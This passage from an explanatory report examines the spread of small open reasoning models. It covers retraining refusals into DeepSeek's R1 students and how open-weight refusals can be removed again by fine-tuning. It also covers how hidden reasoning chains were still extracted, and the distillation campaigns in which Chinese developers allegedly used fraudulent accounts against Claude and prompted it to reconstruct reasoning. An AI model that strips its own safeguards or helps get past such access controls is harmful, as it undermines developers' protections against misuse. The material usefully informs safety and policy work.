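The filter also complicates comparisons with closed models. The figures for o1, GPT-4o and Claude include any filters their companies used, so o1's 9.0 per cent is best compared with the 8.5 per cent R1 scored with its filter. Without the filter, R1 answered unsafely almost three times as often as o1, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how o1 would score unfiltered, so we can't tell how much of that difference comes from the models themselves.

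### Restoring refusals

Developers can train refusals back into a reasoning model. The China Unicom team fine-tuned R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples, some about safety and others containing chains of thought to preserve the models' reasoning. The students' average refusal rate in Chinese rose from 59.4 to 66.9 per cent, and harmful replies halved to 1.6 per cent. Responsible replies rose from 50.7 to 65.9 per cent, above the comparison models' 55.6.

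Any losses in reasoning were small. On MATH-500, score changes ranged from a loss of 3.1 points for the 8B student to a gain of 1.1 for the 14B one. On GPQA, they ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 5.0. Programming scores fell for every model, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. But the safety examples dealt with subjects such as discrimination, which the Chinese test also covers, so the experiment doesn't show that the retrained models would refuse the chemistry requests.

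Other attempts have done more harm. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to copy safe responses. All three became worse at school mathematics and easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Training only on simple refusals made two of the three safer than before, but the loss in mathematics remained.

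The source of the examples may explain part of the difference. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model is instructed to refuse, writes its own refusals with reasoning, and then trains on them. This preserved its reasoning ability. Training one of DeepSeek's students on text from Qwen3-8B instead improved its safety by 25.3 per cent but made its reasoning notably worse. A model's own text is already probable under its parameters, so learning from it should change them less.

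Training a model on safe answers can fail if the reasoning before them is poor. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined why models trained on a reasoning model's safe responses still produced harmful ones. In some training examples, the reasoning didn't identify the request as harmful. In others, it identified the harm but wavered, and even slight wavering was a major cause of later failures. Discarding every flawed example would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data, so the paper recommends preventing the flaws when the reasoning model generates the examples.

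### Retraining by anyone who holds the weights

If a developer restores a model's refusals by fine-tuning, someone else can remove them the same way. DeepSeek acknowledges that further training could compromise the protections in a public model, and OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals in its own worst-case study. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore protect mainly against casual misuse and against harmful answers that a user didn't seek. They protect much less against someone with the skill and motive to retrain the model.

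China Unicom published its retrained models for anyone to download, so a company that runs a chatbot can switch to them. But people who prefer a model that refuses less can keep using DeepSeek's original distilled models.

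## Could the frontier developers have slowed the spread?

Nobody can recall a small reasoning model once its weights are public, so anyone who wanted to slow the spread had to act before then. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, which probably delayed the small copies by a few months. OpenAI had little influence over the other things these models depended on, because Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek were releasing them for free.

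### What each model depended on

To make a small reasoning model, a developer needs a source of long solutions, a base model that can already do some mathematics, a training method and enough computing power. The last column gives processor-hours for the reasoning training unless otherwise noted.

| Small model | Source of long solutions | Base model | Method | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
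| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | About 150 H100-hours |
| DeepSeek's students | R1 | Qwen2.5 and Llama | Fine-tuning | 5,000 hours to generate the examples |
| s1 | Google's Gemini | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | 7 H100-hours |
| DeepScaleR | R1, through DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 3,800 A100-hours |
| QwQ-32B | Not disclosed | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning after a cold start | Not disclosed |
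| VibeThinker-3B | Unnamed teacher models | A 3B Qwen2.5 model for programming | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | $7,800 in total for its smaller predecessor |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | OpenAI | Described only in outline | About 200,000 H100-hours, including pretraining |

OpenAI chose to release gpt-oss-20b. Of the other six entries, only s1 is known to have learned directly from a closed frontier model: it was trained on Gemini's reasoning. Google could have hidden that reasoning from the start, but this would barely have slowed the s1 team. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's reasoning chains with R1's and got a better model.

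The base model was harder to replace than the training examples. s1 needed only a thousand examples because it started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already pretrained. If Alibaba had kept Qwen2.5 private, developers could still have used Llama. DeepSeek's 8B and 70B distilled Llama models both beat o1-preview on AIME 2024, so losing Qwen would have made small reasoning models worse but would not have stopped their spread.

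The methods were public before o1-preview. Supervised fine-tuning is standard practice, and DeepSeek had described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement.

Computing power was no obstacle to training the small student models. A university group can rent 150 hours on an H100 for a few hundred dollars, and no export restriction on chips will prevent that. A large teacher model requires far more computing power. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million processor-hours for V3, the model it turned into R1, and few organisations can afford a run of that size. The spread of small models therefore depended on whether any of the handful of companies that could train a large reasoning model would publish it. A frontier developer could keep its own model private but could not control whether the others published theirs.

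### What hiding the reasoning delayed

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning chains, so nobody could train on them directly. It also said little about its method, and some imitators guessed wrong. Huang and colleagues first produced long solutions by tree search, in which a program explores many possible next steps and writes the dead ends into the training example. They found this effective but expensive, and then turned to prompting o1. DeepSeek tried tree search and a network that scores each step of a solution, and reported little success with either. It published those failures along with the method that worked, which saved later developers from repeating them.

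We can estimate the delay from hiding o1-preview's reasoning chains by looking at how quickly developers copied reasoning they could read. NovaSky released Sky-T1 44 days after the release of its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. If OpenAI had shown o1-preview's chains on 12 September 2024, a comparable student might have appeared in late October. The first small models that clearly matched o1-preview in mathematics came out on 20 January 2025, so hiding the chains delayed them by about three months. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that someone would have ignored OpenAI's terms of use and published the result.

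Hiding the chains of thought did not stop all copying, since Huang and colleagues still got o1 to write out long solutions. Citing OpenAI's terms, they said that the work was strictly for research and that they would not disclose it fully.

The barrier lasted only until other companies showed their own models' reasoning. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 on its website on 20 November, with its reasoning visible, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview a week later. Google's Gemini followed in December and the full R1 in January. Hiding reasoning slows the copying of long solutions only if every developer with a good reasoning model does it.

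Reinforcement learning also let large models such as R1-Zero learn to reason without seeing another model's chains of thought. The same approach took a 32B model only slightly past o1-preview on AIME 2024. If nobody had published a large reasoning model, small ones might have stayed near o1-preview's level for much longer. DeepSeek's decision to release R1 and the smaller models trained on its outputs was therefore the one that mattered most for small models.

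### Did R1 learn from o1?

Many of the small models were trained directly or indirectly on R1's outputs. If R1 had learned its reasoning from o1's outputs, tighter control of o1's interface could have slowed the development of all these models.

OpenAI suspected this early and began raising concerns privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) about a later memo. In that memo, sent to a House of Representatives committee in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers and of using new, disguised methods to get around its defences. In written testimony that April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack.

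DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained some text from those models. The same is true of nearly any model trained on recent web text, and it is very different from deliberately collecting o1's answers.

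The NSA, CISA and FBI made a more detailed accusation in September 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the period they give.

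More importantly, o1 is not on the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which did exist before R1, don't write long chains of thought. DeepSeek could have taken ordinary training examples from them, but R1 could not have learned its long reasoning that way. The advisory says that DeepSeek targeted reasoning capabilities, so it could have used o1. The published evidence doesn't show that it did, and R1-Zero's results suggest that it didn't need to.

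### The wider dispute over copying

The copiers themselves published the best-documented cases. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and its findings appear in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers describe using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Huang and colleagues' use of o1 is another example. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, so a developer who does this without permission may be breaking a contract.

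American developers also train their models on the output of other developers' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

The evidence for the largest alleged campaigns comes from the accusers' own records. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In some prompts, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce chains of thought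 to train on.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and information from other firms. In two cases, it says the data also pointed to particular employees. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has a stake in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The accusation may still be true, and Mahmood testified that Google and xAI have made similar ones.

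China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations in the September advisory groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims. Chen and Li add that the advisory offered no evidence. Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private talks in July, when, according to a US official quoted by Reuters, they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

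A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In mathematics, the small models support the second view, because their best-documented teachers, QwQ-32B-Preview and R1, were both Chinese. Anthropic's accusations mostly concern tool use and programming, for which developers have fewer good open teachers.

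### Making copying harder

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show users summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full chains. Researchers have also looked for ways to alter a model's output so that a student model trained on it learns less. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that these defences can look effective right after the student has learned to imitate the output, but lose most of their effect after further training with reinforcement learning. The experiments covered only students of up to 3 billion parameters.

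Blocking access may work better. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, put its false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and its figures can't include copying it failed to detect. Tom's Hardware points out that developers can also buy records of conversations other people had through legitimate accounts.

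Even a 99 per cent cut may leave enough examples to train a reasoning model. It would reduce the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek to 1,500, and the s1 team needed only 1,000 examples. The comparison is crude, because most of those exchanges would make poor mathematics examples and Anthropic's 99 per cent figure refers to reasoning tokens. A 1.5B student would also need far more than 1,500 examples. But a developer with a strong 32B base model needs so few good examples that only an almost perfect defence would stop it.

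The US government has so far done more to warn about such copying than to punish it. On 22 April 2026, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The act would require the government to assess the copying and name those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The next day, the White House science office issued a memo on the copying that directs agencies to share intelligence with American developers and help with their defences. The memo announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web.

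The September advisory recommends better detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese model developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the act.

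These measures would not have slowed much of the early spread. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built s1, Sky-T1 and DeepScaleR using models that anyone could download or, in Gemini's case, use online. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committee chairmen have since proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems, but such a ban would not have affected these researchers either.

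### Would restraint have bought more than months?

One view is that a frontier developer that holds back only delays the spread by a few months. Several teams were close behind OpenAI. DeepSeek showed its preview ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba's followed a week later. Moonshot described its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, also trained by reinforcement learning, in the same week that R1 was released. Because the method's main parts were already public and so many teams were working on it, one company's silence would probably not have delayed reasoning models for long.

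The opposing view is that OpenAI hid the chains of thought but revealed something more valuable, that long reasoning was worth paying for. All of these teams published after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, and Huang and colleagues write that o1's announcement "catalyzed a race" to replicate it. For a company deciding whether to spend millions on an uncertain method, OpenAI's published results were probably more useful than a few thousand chains of thought.

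How much the o1 demonstration sped up other developers depends on when they started. Ten weeks is a short time to plan, build and train a reasoning model, so DeepSeek may have been well under way before September 2024. If so, R1 might have appeared only slightly later without o1. If DeepSeek began working seriously because of o1, R1 could have been delayed without it by much more than the three months gained by hiding the chains of thought. There is no public account of when the work began, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

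To withhold the demonstration that thinking longer raises scores, OpenAI would have had to do much more than hide o1's chains of thought. It would have had to keep the model and its scores private, give up the revenue, and trust Google and Anthropic not to announce something similar. Secrecy would also have hurt everyone else, because governments and outside researchers would have learned later what the best models could do while the developers continued to improve them in private.

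Restraint by frontier developers can now do little to slow the spread of skill in contest mathematics, because people have already downloaded R1's weights and many sets of worked solutions. It could matter more for abilities that small models do not yet have, such as carrying out long attacks on computer networks. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai copied the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If that is right, better defences against copying could delay the spread of those capabilities to small models, even if other developers could still train the same skills themselves.

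A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile. George Whitesides, a congressman sponsoring a bill on voluntary standards against distillation, argues that every month of protection is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. This is plausible in cyber security, where software companies can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. The benefit is less clear in biology, where preparations such as new vaccines or tighter controls on laboratory supplies usually take years.
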